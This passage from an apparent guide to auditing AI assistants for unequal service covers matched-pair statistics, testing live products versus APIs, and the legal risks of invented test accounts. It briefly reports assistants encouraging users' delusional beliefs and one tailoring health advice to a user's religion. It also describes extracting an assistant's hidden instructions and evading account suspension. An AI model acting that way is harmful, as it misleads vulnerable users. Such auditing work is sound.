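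### Why matching saves tests

Suppose that an assistant serves group A well 90 percent of the time and group B 85 percent of the time. The auditor sends each request once under each identity, and the pairs of answers divide like this:

| | B served well | B served badly |
|---|---|---|
| A served well | 80% | 10% |
| A served badly | 5% | 5% |

In 85 percent of pairs, both users get the same result, often because the question was easy or hard for anyone. The gap comes from the other 15 percent, where A alone does well twice as often as B alone. If the assistant treated the groups alike, these pairs would split about evenly. McNemar's test, the standard test for matched yes-or-no results, checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would usually produce.

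Without matching, the two groups' questions might differ in difficulty, and the auditor would need extra tests to rule that out as the cause of a gap.

The number of tests also depends on how often the auditor is willing to be wrong. At the usual 5 percent significance level, an audit of a perfectly fair assistant raises a false alarm one time in twenty. Power is the chance of detecting a gap of the assumed size if it exists. The usual choice is 80 percent, so one audit in five would still miss the gap. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, gives a formula published by Connor in 1987. For these two settings it becomes:

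n = [(1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)) / g]²

- n is the number of pairs;
- d is the share of pairs in which only one user gets good service, here 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15;
- g is the gap, here 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05;
- 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, counting gaps in either direction;
- 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power.

The auditor needs about 469 matched pairs, or 938 messages. Without matching, they would need about 686 tests per group, or 1,372 messages, so matching cuts the total by nearly a third.

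How much matching reduces the number of tests needed depends on how closely the two answers in a pair resemble each other. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 when one result doesn't help predict the other and 1 when the two always agree. At a correlation of 0, matching doesn't reduce the number of tests at all. In an example from Stata with 100 pairs and a gap of 10 points, the chance of detecting the gap rises from 35 percent at a correlation of 0.2 to 87 percent at 0.8. In the worked case, the correlation is about 0.33.

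An auditor won't know d in advance and has to estimate it from a pilot. If 25 percent of pairs disagreed instead of 15, detecting the same 5-point gap would take 783 pairs. The size of the gap matters even more, since detecting a gap half as large, 2.5 points, takes about four times as many pairs.

### Asking again and asking something new

It is tempting to write 47 questions, ask each one ten times under both identities, and count 470 pairs. But if an assistant misreads a question whenever the verb is missing, ten repeats of that question reveal one weakness ten times. The auditor has to multiply the number of pairs by this factor:

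factor = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of times the auditor asks each question, and r is the correlation between the A-minus-B differences for the same question. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the audit needs 469 × 2.8, or about 1,313 pairs. That takes 132 questions instead of 47.

| Times each question is asked | Questions needed | Messages in total |
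|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 | 938 |
| 2 | 282 | 1,128 |
| 5 | 169 | 1,690 |
| 10 | 132 | 2,640 |
| 50 | 102 | 10,200 |

With fewer than 94 questions, no number of repeats would be enough.

Ignoring this kind of resemblance can make a result look much more precise than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be off by chance, tripled when he accounted for questions sharing a passage. Ten rewordings of one question about library cards would create the same problem in an audit. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for analysing language model tests, handles matched questions and repeated answers, so an auditor doesn't have to program the corrections.

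Repeats are still useful because a single answer may be a fluke. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) distinguishes the noise that arises because an assistant answers the same question differently each time from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Repeats reduce only the first kind, which he found was usually the larger in comparisons between models. On a set of 164 programming questions, two models had to differ by 11 points to count as significantly different. Pairing the questions and averaging many answers to each reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

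Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that on a large set of exam questions, asking each one three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget mainly on new questions. This is compatible with Wang's advice, which is for an auditor whose list of questions is fixed. An auditor who can write more questions should do that first, because a new question reduces both kinds of noise and a repeat reduces only one.

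An audit may only need to cover a fixed list of questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. If a town wants to know whether its assistant handles the 40 questions on its help page equally well for everyone, the auditor can ask those 40 many times. To draw any conclusion about residents' questions in general, the auditor needs many more than 40 different questions.

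Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Auditors with developer access sometimes set it to zero to try to remove chance from the results, but Miller advises against this. At zero, a model that used to answer one true-or-false question correctly 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time may always get the first right and the second wrong. Scores then vary more between questions, and the audit no longer measures what ordinary users receive.

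### Names and graders need variety too

The same reasoning applies to names. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of how a language model reviews scientific papers, collected 400,000 responses but used only four names for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so one unusual name would supply a quarter of its group's results no matter how many times the researchers repeated the test. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, used 40 first names for each of eight groups.

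An auditor can check whether a result depends on one name by leaving out each name in turn and recalculating the gap, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) did with five names per group. Suppose group A gets good service 90 percent of the time, and the rates for group B's five names are 90, 90, 89, 90 and 66 percent. Group B's average is 85 percent, 5 points below group A's. Without the last name, it is 89.75 percent, and the gap almost disappears. A person with that name would still have grounds for complaint, but the audit would not have shown that the assistant serves group B worse.

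Running more tests also doesn't correct a grader's bias. Messing compared a single machine judge with the average of three judges using five wordings of the instructions. Ranges calculated from the single judge's scores were supposed to contain that average 95 percent of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, they did so only 78 percent of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the ranges around that one judge's scores. Even a precisely measured gap of 1 point may therefore be the result of marking error.

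### Testing the assistant against itself

Auditors can measure how often chance alone changes the result by sending each request twice as group A and comparing the two answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which compares a model with itself, so the true difference is known to be zero.

Suppose the two answers to A disagree in 12 percent of pairs, while answers to A and B disagree in 15 percent. An auditor who reported that "changing the identity changed the result 15 percent of the time" would be blaming identity for disagreements that are mostly due to chance. This objection doesn't apply to the 5-point gap, because chance disagreements should favour each group about equally.

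*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites work in which Bellibatlu and colleagues reran unchanged prompts through a medical assistant program. The program's decisions differed in 2.5 to 23.7 percent of pairs, depending on the model behind it, so no single allowance for chance will suit every product.

The opposite check is to plant a gap and see whether the analysis finds it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether five models judged job, loan and medical cases differently when only the name changed. It also planted disparities in the medical rankings. The analysis recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. An auditor can do the same by taking two sets of answers to group A and replacing 5 percent of the good ones in one set with bad ones.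 If the analysis misses that gap, its failure to find one between A and B is only weak evidence that the groups get equal service.

### Many groups and many outcomes

An audit that compares many groups on many measures, as Hamer's study did, risks false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues made nine comparisons for each trait and type of library, so they required a p-value below 0.05 / 9, or 0.0056. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real gap. The stricter threshold requires more data. With nine comparisons, finding the 5-point gap takes about 781 pairs per comparison instead of 469.

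Harvey and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni. Suppose five comparisons produce p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60. Bonferroni sets a limit of 0.01 for all of them, and only the first passes. Benjamini-Hochberg sets limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, from the smallest p-value to the largest. It accepts every result up to the last one that falls within its limit, so the first three pass. Bonferroni limits the chance of making even one false claim, while Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false claims among those the auditor makes. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for problems to investigate, but Bonferroni is safer when an auditor plans to publicly accuse a company of discrimination on one particular point.

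Testing combinations of identities takes many more tests. If the auditor divides 469 pairs comparing Black and white users equally among richer men, poorer men, richer women and poorer women, each combination gets about 117. Finding a 5-point racial gap within each combination would take 469 pairs per combination, or 1,876 in all. Roughly the same total is needed to show that the racial gap is 5 points larger for women than for men. Wang and colleagues cited the sample size required as a reason for not testing combinations of race and sex. But leaving combinations out can hide the worst treatment, as the biography tests of Claude showed, so it is better to test one or two likely combinations with enough pairs than to test all of them with too few.

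Dividing the data can also undo the matching. In a side test of different wordings, Vohra and Ravikiran at first seemed to find that models rated Black applicants 0.32 points lower than white applicants on a five-point scale. But the Black and white names in that part of the data were on different applications. Among applications that appeared with both Black and white names, the difference was 0.01 points.

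### Writing the plan down first

An auditor who tries several measures, groups and ways of excluding odd answers will probably find a significant result, and may sincerely come to believe that the audit was meant to test for it. To guard against this, the auditor can register the analysis by depositing a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan should state the main measure, the groups, the numbers of questions, names and repeats, how to treat refusals and failed connections, who or what will grade the answers, and which correction to apply. Some public registries keep a plan private until an agreed date, which suits a hidden audit.

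The plan should also say when testing stops. If auditors check the results five times along the way and stop as soon as a gap looks significant, the false-alarm rate rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

Researchers who register their analysis in advance can still add to it later. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test and 36 planned comparisons in advance, and none of the 36 was significant after correction. They then extended the study, disclosed that they had done so after seeing the results, and reported the additions separately. Young and Matthews didn't register their analysis, which makes it weaker evidence, but they honestly describe it as exploratory.

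### Showing that service is equal

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish equality, as the small library studies showed. To support a claim of equality, the auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. An audit can't prove exact equality, but it can show that the gap lies within this margin.

Take a margin of 3 points. The auditor calculates a 90 percent confidence interval, a range that would contain the real gap in 90 percent of such audits. If the whole range lies between −3 and +3, the auditor can call the service equal within 3 points. The range is 90 percent rather than 95 because the method combines two one-sided tests, one against a gap of 3 points in A's favour and one against a gap of 3 in B's, each at the 5 percent level. For matched pairs the range is:

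g ± 1.645 × √((d − g²) / n)

Suppose that A alone gets good service in 8 percent of pairs and B alone in 7 percent. The measured gap is 1 point, but what it supports depends on the size of the audit:

| Pairs | 90% range for the gap | Significant difference? | Equal within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.8 to 3.8 points | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −0.4 to 2.4 points | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.4 to 1.6 points | Yes | Yes |

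The audit of 500 pairs has shown neither a gap nor equal service, so the auditor should report the result as inconclusive. The audit of 10,000 pairs has found a real gap, but it is smaller than the auditor had decided would matter, so the service is equal within the margin.

Showing equality usually requires more tests than finding a large gap. If the true gap is zero and 15 percent of pairs disagree, an auditor needs about 1,430 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing equality within 3 points. If the true gap is 1 point, the auditor needs about 2,300. Both figures assume each question is asked once. Asking each question ten times, with a correlation of 0.2 between repeats, would again multiply them by 2.8.

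Young and Matthews's study contains both kinds of null result. They gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same medical cases with different patients, and none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. They could show that every difference in ratings of the patient's pain was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, which could give a hospital some reassurance. But in the first part of the study, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe strong painkillers, so a hospital could take very little reassurance from that result.

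An auditor has to set the margin before seeing the data, or they could choose one just wide enough to cover the gap they found. Vohra and Ravikiran based theirs on the gaps reported in an earlier study. They could rule out a penalty that large for rankings of job applicants, but not for loans or medical cases. For a public service, people from the affected groups should help set the margin, since they are the ones harmed if it is too wide.

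### Whether a real gap matters

A 3-point margin may be reasonable for questions about opening hours and far too wide for questions about medicines. The number of people affected is easy to estimate:

extra bad answers = requests from group B × gap

Suppose group B sends a shop's assistant a million requests a month and the gap is 1 point, which means 10,000 extra bad answers. If each wastes two minutes of a customer's time, the group loses about 333 hours a month, although hardly any individual would notice. A clinic's assistant with the same gap might receive only 5,000 questions about medicines from the group and give 50 extra bad answers. If one in 25 of those leads somebody to take the wrong dose, the gap harms two people a month. The clinic's gap is more urgent, despite producing far fewer bad answers.

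A false answer can do more harm than a refusal because the user may not detect it. If an assistant wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, they may never apply or learn what they lost. An auditor should therefore separate false answers from refusals before estimating the harm.

Averages can hide how severe a gap is for some people. A 5-point gap could mean that everyone in group B gets slightly worse service, or that a tenth of them get service that is 50 points worse. It also helps to report failure rates. If group A gets good service 90 percent of the time and group B gets it 85 percent of the time, their failure rates are 10 and 15 percent, so group B has 50 percent more failures. Readers need both figures, because "5 points" alone makes the gap sound small and "50 percent more failures" alone makes it sound large.

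Some gaps are large enough to need little of this arithmetic. Rufus's failures rose by 63 points on product questions without a verb, which is more than any sensible margin would allow. It is harder to decide what to do about an inconclusive result. With 500 pairs, the gap in the table could plausibly be as large as 3.8 points. A shop could reasonably collect more data before changing anything. At the clinic, a gap that size would mean 190 extra bad answers and seven or eight people harmed each month, so the clinic should start looking for the cause while testing continues.

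## Running the tests on the live service within the law

After working out how many pairs to send, an auditor must choose where to send them. The auditor can test the product that the public uses, a copy of it that the auditor builds, or the model through its programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to the model. Only tests of the real product show what users get, but companies often forbid the invented accounts and automatic messages that a large test would need.

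### Why tests of the model can mislead

Most researchers test AI assistants through the API, where a program can send thousands of requests cheaply. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) checked whether API results also hold for the chat websites. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to the websites and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, covering seven systems. Every system scored higher through the API, by 3.4 points on average, and gave more consistent answers when asked again.

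The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website. They added hidden instructions that people had extracted from the products and posted online, and in separate tests they varied the randomness and the amount of reasoning. The instructions made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average difference in accuracy, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The companies don't reveal which version of a model answers on the website, so part of the difference may come from the website using a different version.

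If the website lowers both groups' scores by 3.4 points, the service gap between them stays the same. This study didn't compare groups of users, but it did test whether models fall back on stereotypes. On that test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 percent to 91.5) but lower on the website (90.8 to 93.9). A city that chose between them using the API scores would have picked the model that did worse on the website.

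An auditor can't correct for the difference between ChatGPT and the API by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because its direction changes between model versions. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patients' questions to both. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT asked the user for more information in 76 percent of replies, compared with 54 percent through the API. With GPT-5.4, it did so in 52 percent, compared with 77 percent through the API. The medical content differed much less.

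Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a similar reversal in long conversations with a simulated user who held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. The older ChatGPT-4o encouraged those beliefs more through the API than on the website, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API than in their chat products.

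The API is still a good place for a pilot. An auditor can use it to find requests that might produce a gap, then send those and a random sample of the rest to the real product.

### The copy of Rufus

Some products, such as Amazon's Rufus, have no API. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus by hand and also built a copy of it by giving GPT-4o-mini instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own, though they couldn't verify that claim. A program could then send the copy 1,620 prompts, more than twice as many as the researchers had typed into the app.

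The copy and the real Rufus agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether a reply was "unsure", meaning that it asked for clarification or lacked the information. Like the original, the copy did worse with minoritized dialects. But agreement of 90 percent may be less impressive than it sounds. If each assistant were unsure in only 5 percent of its replies, and did so at random, they would already agree this often:

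0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The copy also had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers couldn't score its answers as right or wrong. Testing the copy therefore couldn't have revealed Rufus's trouble with questions that lack a verb.

Harvey and colleagues advise against testing a copy of a product if the auditor can afford to test the real one, or doesn't know which model and instructions the product uses. They consider Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring assistant, better suited to copying than Rufus because Khanmigo's model was public knowledge and, in October 2024, they got realistic-looking instructions from it just by asking. But Khanmigo used a calculator that a copy would lack, so a copy's arithmetic mistakes wouldn't show that Khanmigo makes them too. The researchers recommend a small test of the real product alongside any copy.

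I think a copy is most useful after an audit has found a gap. The auditor can make one change at a time, such as editing the instructions or removing a filter, and see whether the gap goes away. That may suggest a cause, which the company can then check in the real product.

### Setting up the accounts

Accounts can differ in many ways besides the identity cue. If the cue is in the message, as with dialect, the auditor can use one pool of accounts and alternate which account sends which version. If the cue is in the account, as with a name or a stored memory, each group needs several accounts.

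Companies often test changes on a random share of their users. If half of all accounts are on a new model and the auditor uses one account per group, there is a 50 percent chance that the two groups get different models, which could explain the whole gap. Using ten accounts per group makes a large imbalance much less likely. The auditor can then leave out each account in turn, as with names.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues used eleven new accounts. All accounts with a given company had the same subscription and settings, and all requests came from the same network. Each trial began in a clean browser and each question in a new chat. The researchers also turned off memory and, where they could, web search. That made sense for comparing a website with an API, but an audit of everyday service should leave on any feature that is on by default for new users. The researchers' ChatGPT accounts were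 on the Enterprise plan, which OpenAI sells to organisations, so the results may not hold for the free version.

A user's plan can determine which model they get. When Pu and colleagues collected their main data, every ChatGPT user got GPT-5.3 by default, while only subscribers could use GPT-5.4. An auditor should test the plan that most people in the affected group use. If poorer users are mostly on the free plan, they may get worse answers than richer users even though the assistant treats everyone on the free plan alike. A matched test within one plan can't detect that, so the auditor also has to compare the plans.

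New accounts represent new users, who may be served differently than people with a long history. In Wang, Ho and Koyejo's *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), 800 people pasted 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the API named Tesla 93 percent of the time, while the users' accounts named it 35 percent of the time. Memory might have more serious effects. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health advice to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung.

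To test memory, the auditor can write two short conversation histories that match in topic and length and differ only in what they reveal about the user, then enter each history into several accounts before the test. Every test question becomes part of the account's history, so the auditor should delete it afterwards or retire the account after a few questions. If memory isn't part of the test, a setting such as ChatGPT's Temporary Chat keeps each conversation out of memory.

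Assistants can also estimate a user's location from the internet connection. Both halves of a pair should use the same network, unless the auditor is testing the effect of location.

### Sending the pairs and keeping a record

Both messages in a pair should be sent close together, in case the product changes in between. Wang, Baumann and colleagues had a program open a new chat in every session, enter the question and wait until all the sessions were ready. It then submitted the questions within seconds of each other. Two people working by hand can do almost as well by pressing Enter together. Someone working alone should choose at random which version to send first.

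Message limits make the order of requests more important. In 2025, ChatGPT moved free users to a smaller, weaker model once they had used up their message allowance. If an auditor had sent all of group A's requests before group B's from the same free account, more of group B's answers would have come from the weaker model.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a limit. At that pace, an audit of 8,000 messages takes at least 160 hours, or nearly a week.

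For each message, the auditor should save:

- the exact time, the account and its plan;
- the location, the settings and the model name on the screen;
- the full text of the request and the reply, with any links;
- a screenshot of the whole exchange;
- any error, refusal to load or second attempt.

The screenshot matters because copied text can omit part of what the user saw. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's copy button left out a short introduction shown above the final answer, so they had to select the text by hand. They also selected ChatGPT's special health mode for all 50 questions, but it came on for only 42. The other eight were about somebody else's health. The auditor needs to know if a feature like this comes on for only one half of a pair.

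### What happened to 1,120 accounts on X

Some researchers now let AI agents run the test accounts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues did this on X (formerly Twitter) from 5 to 28 November 2024 for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). The study shows what can happen to a large set of invented accounts on a live service, although X's feed isn't an AI assistant.

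The researchers wrote 14 personas with different backgrounds and politics and planned 80 accounts for each. They gave GPT-4o the persona and each post, and used its output to determine whether the account would like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. All accounts for a persona had the same instructions. A quarter of them kept the persona's original profile, and the rest gave X a different location, age or gender. The researchers could therefore see how X responded to a changed profile without changing the user's behavior.

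X's algorithmic feed showed these accounts 39 percent more toxic posts and 23 percent more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. Left-leaning posts didn't increase significantly. Changing the location, age or gender had no significant average effect after correction for multiple comparisons. For particular personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. The researchers treat this part as exploratory.

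The paper's abstract lists 1,120 deployed accounts, but only 826 passed X's verification, according to its appendix. Half of those were active for 12 days or fewer. The plan allowed for 26,880 days of browsing (1,120 accounts for 24 days each), and the accounts completed 9,733, or 36 percent. An auditor who expected similar losses would need to start with nearly three times as many accounts to get the planned amount of browsing.

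The losses also differed between versions of the profile. Of 280 planned accounts in each set, 219 with the original profile got through sign-up, compared with 191 with the changed location. A spread this wide among the four sets would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Morosini and colleagues argue that failed sign-ups can't bias their results, because the accounts within each set were interchangeable. They also checked that the surviving accounts stayed active for similar lengths of time. But auditors testing for equal service should count failed sign-ups, like the libraries' missing replies, because a company might reject more accounts with Arab names.

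To avoid having their accounts suspended, the researchers imitated human pauses, gave each account a home internet address in the right state and automated the e-mail checks. Anyone who plans to do the same should talk to a lawyer first, as they did.

### Whether breaking the terms of use is a crime

The main American law here is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to get information from a computer "without authorization". Researchers long feared that the phrase covered anyone who broke a website's terms of use. The case closest to an audit for unequal service is *Sandvig v. Barr*, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided in March 2020.

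Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, two computer scientists, wanted to test whether hiring websites ranked people differently by race or gender. They planned to create invented job seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn, which the sites' terms prohibited. They would pay any fees and state in each profile that it wasn't real. Judge John Bates concluded that this would not be a crime under the Act. He reasoned that terms of use are long, changeable and seldom read, and that punishing people for breaking them would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". In his view, the offence of unauthorised access requires bypassing a barrier that checks who is entitled to enter, such as a password, and someone who makes an account and logs in with its password hasn't bypassed anything.

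Morosini and colleagues overstate a ruling when they write in a footnote that a court "allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service". The judge decided only that breaking a consumer site's terms isn't in itself a federal computer crime, and he noted that it might still have civil consequences. He didn't decide whether access becomes unauthorised once a company sends a letter telling someone to stop, or how the law treats researchers who use a real business's details to get into a restricted area.

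The ACLU of DC, which represented the professors, notes in its *Sandvig v. Barr* case summary that this was one judge's opinion and that no order prevented the government from prosecuting. It dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, which it regards as confirming the professors' victory. The Supreme Court narrowed the law, but left open in a footnote whether contractual limits can ever make access unauthorised.

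The Department of Justice provided more practical reassurance in May 2022 with a charging policy that lists "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" as an example of conduct that doesn't by itself justify federal charges. A later administration can change that policy, and states have their own computer-crime laws.

Companies can also sue under the federal Act. Amazon sued Perplexity under it in November 2025 over an AI agent that shopped on Amazon for Perplexity's users. Amazon complained that the agent posed as an ordinary browser and continued after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity is a business, not an auditor, but Amazon would probably make the same argument against anyone who sent disguised agents to test Rufus.

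### What the companies' terms forbid

By 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms required accurate registration details and prohibited automatically extracting ChatGPT's output or trying to get around message limits. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibited using bots or scripts to access Claude without an API key or explicit permission. Google's terms prohibited fake accounts and, outside its own testing programmes, tricking its AI services with adversarial prompts. The rule on adversarial prompts might cover attempts to extract an assistant's hidden instructions to use in a copy of the assistant. Companies often revise these terms, so an auditor should save the version in force on each day of testing.

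An auditor who breaks the terms of service will most likely only lose the account, but that can still end a project. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers, which cut off their access to Facebook's library of advertisements.

A lawsuit for breach of contract is less likely but more expensive. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that hiQ Labs, a company that analysed LinkedIn profiles, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying pages automatically and having contractors use fake accounts. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it. An academic audit does much less commercial harm, but a university's lawyers will still want to know about the case.

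### Whether a tester can sue

If the audit finds discrimination, anyone who sues over it in US federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. It isn't obvious that testers have one, since they never wanted the apartment or job they asked about.

*Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) began when a fair-housing group sent Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, to ask about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. The company told Coleman that nothing was available and told Willis that there were vacancies. The Fair Housing Act gives everyone, whatever their race, a right to truthful information about available housing. The Supreme Court ruled that the lie had injured Coleman even if she expected it and had no intention of renting. Willis had been told the truth, so he had no such injury.

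Later cases have made testers' right to sue less certain. In 2000 a federal appeals court let job testers sue under the main law against employment discrimination, but not under an older law on the equal right to make contracts, since they didn't want the jobs. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required people who sue to show a concrete harm, even where a company has broken a statute. The Court could have applied this rule to testers in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023). Deborah Laufer, who is disabled, had sued hundreds of hotels over missing accessibility information on their websites, though she didn't plan to stay at them. She withdrew her case, and the Court dismissed it without deciding whether she could sue.

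In *Havens* the Court also let the fair-housing group itself sue, because the company's conduct had drained its resources. In a 2024 case about an abortion drug, the Court called *Havens* unusual and ruled that an organisation can't create standing just by spending money to oppose something. A group that wants to sue over an AI assistant therefore can't rely on the cost of its audit alone for standing.

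*Havens* would fit fairly well if a rental site's assistant told a Black tester that no apartments were available and told a white tester that some were. It fits a shop's assistant badly, because no similar law gives customers a right to truthful information about products like pot lids. It's also doubtful that anyone suffers an injury when a program plays the test user, so an auditor who may want to sue should have people send some of the requests. Auditors without standing can still publish their results or take them to a regulator, and a real customer who received the same treatment may be able to sue.

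### Access rules in the European Union

A 2013 EU directive on attacks against computer systems states in its preamble that breaking terms of use shouldn't by itself lead to criminal liability. National laws vary, so an auditor still needs legal advice for each country.

The Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to data, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study risks to society, including discrimination. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Researchers who meet somewhat lighter conditions can get data that is already public on the platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data, and objected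 to X's ban on automated collection by eligible researchers.

None of this gives auditors a right to open fake accounts, and an assistant's private reply to a test user probably doesn't count as public data. A vetted researcher could instead ask for real conversations or a company's own test results. Amazon's store is a designated platform, so a request about Rufus seems possible. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for designation, but a service that large must still be designated before researchers have a right to request its data, so an auditor should check the Commission's list.

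The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help, but it gives other researchers no right to test anything. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies to offer an API that reproduces what consumers see. That would remove most of the need for automated accounts, although auditors would still have to check occasionally that the API matched the real product.

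### Promises not to punish researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts, provided the researchers act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Universities or other independent bodies could decide in advance who qualifies, so that companies couldn't exclude their critics. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

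OpenAI and Anthropic have promised not to sue people who look for security flaws under their disclosure policies. Those promises may not cover tests for unequal service, because a worse answer to a dialect speaker isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. An auditor should check whether the company under test has adopted it, and whether its version covers bias.

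Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But the chapter concerns severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and the promise is for evaluators to whom the company has given access. An outsider who opens accounts to look for unequal service shouldn't count on its protection.

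### What the auditor risks

The table applies to the United States and assumes that the auditor does no other harm.

| Action | Federal computer crime? | Other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typing questions by hand into one's own account | No | Very little |
| Sending automated requests through a paid API | No | A closed account if the content breaks the rules |
| Opening an account under an invented name | Not by itself, under *Sandvig* | A closed account, or less often a lawsuit |
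| Running the chat website with a program | Probably not by itself | A closed account, or less often a lawsuit |
| Continuing after a letter or a block | Unsettled | A lawsuit |
| Using a real business's details to enter a restricted area | Unsettled | A lawsuit |
| Breaking through a password barrier | Very likely | A lawsuit |

An auditor can avoid most of these risks by paying real users to send the requests by hand, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo did. Their participants needed no invented accounts or automation. The researchers limited each participant to 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer surveys. At that rate, the 469 matched pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap would take 73 people. Each person could send both versions of a dialect request in separate temporary chats, so differences between accounts cancel out. This works less well for names, because the account may already contain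 the user's own name. The auditor should also tell participants if the company's terms could put their accounts at risk, because they may have years of conversations to lose.

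## Repeating the audit and getting faults corrected

Most hidden tests of libraries ended with a report. Childers, in Allen's volume, knew of few true experiments in which researchers tested a service, trained its staff and tested it again. In the most prominent one, by Hernon and McClure, the training had no effect. Maryland's public libraries got much better results, and their experience is the best guide to using an audit to improve an AI assistant's service.

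### Maryland's training and retests

In 1981 several library administrators in Maryland asked the state's education department to help them measure their reference service. *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service* (Dyson, 1999) describes what the department did. After a pilot in five library systems, the department tested 60 branches in 22 of the state's 24 systems in 1983. Proxies asked every branch the same 40 questions, half in person and half by telephone, for a total of 2,400.

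Librarians answered about 55 percent of questions correctly, according to Arthur's *Peer Coaching in a University Reference Department* (1990). Accuracy was related to how librarians handled the request, not to the size of the staff or the reference collection, how busy the desk was, or how long the exchange lasted. The accurate librarians asked open questions, repeated the request in their own words, seemed interested and comfortable, and checked at the end that the patron had what they needed. Some of this may result from knowing the answer, since a librarian who knows it will naturally seem comfortable.

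The department then trained more than 200 staff from 14 systems in these behaviours. In a three-day workshop, they practised on real patrons' questions, taking turns as librarian, patron and observer. Back at work, they used a checklist, and colleagues coached one another. When proxies tested the same 60 branches again, trained librarians answered more than 77 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for untrained librarians.

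So there was a comparison group, and Dyson attributes the difference to the training. But she doesn't mention random assignment or give the two groups' starting scores. If both groups started at 55 percent, the trained librarians gained 22 points and the others 5, so the training was worth 17 points. Perhaps the better libraries sent more people, though. If the trained group had started at 60 percent and the other at 50, the effect would be much smaller:

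(77 − 60) − (60 − 50) = 7 points

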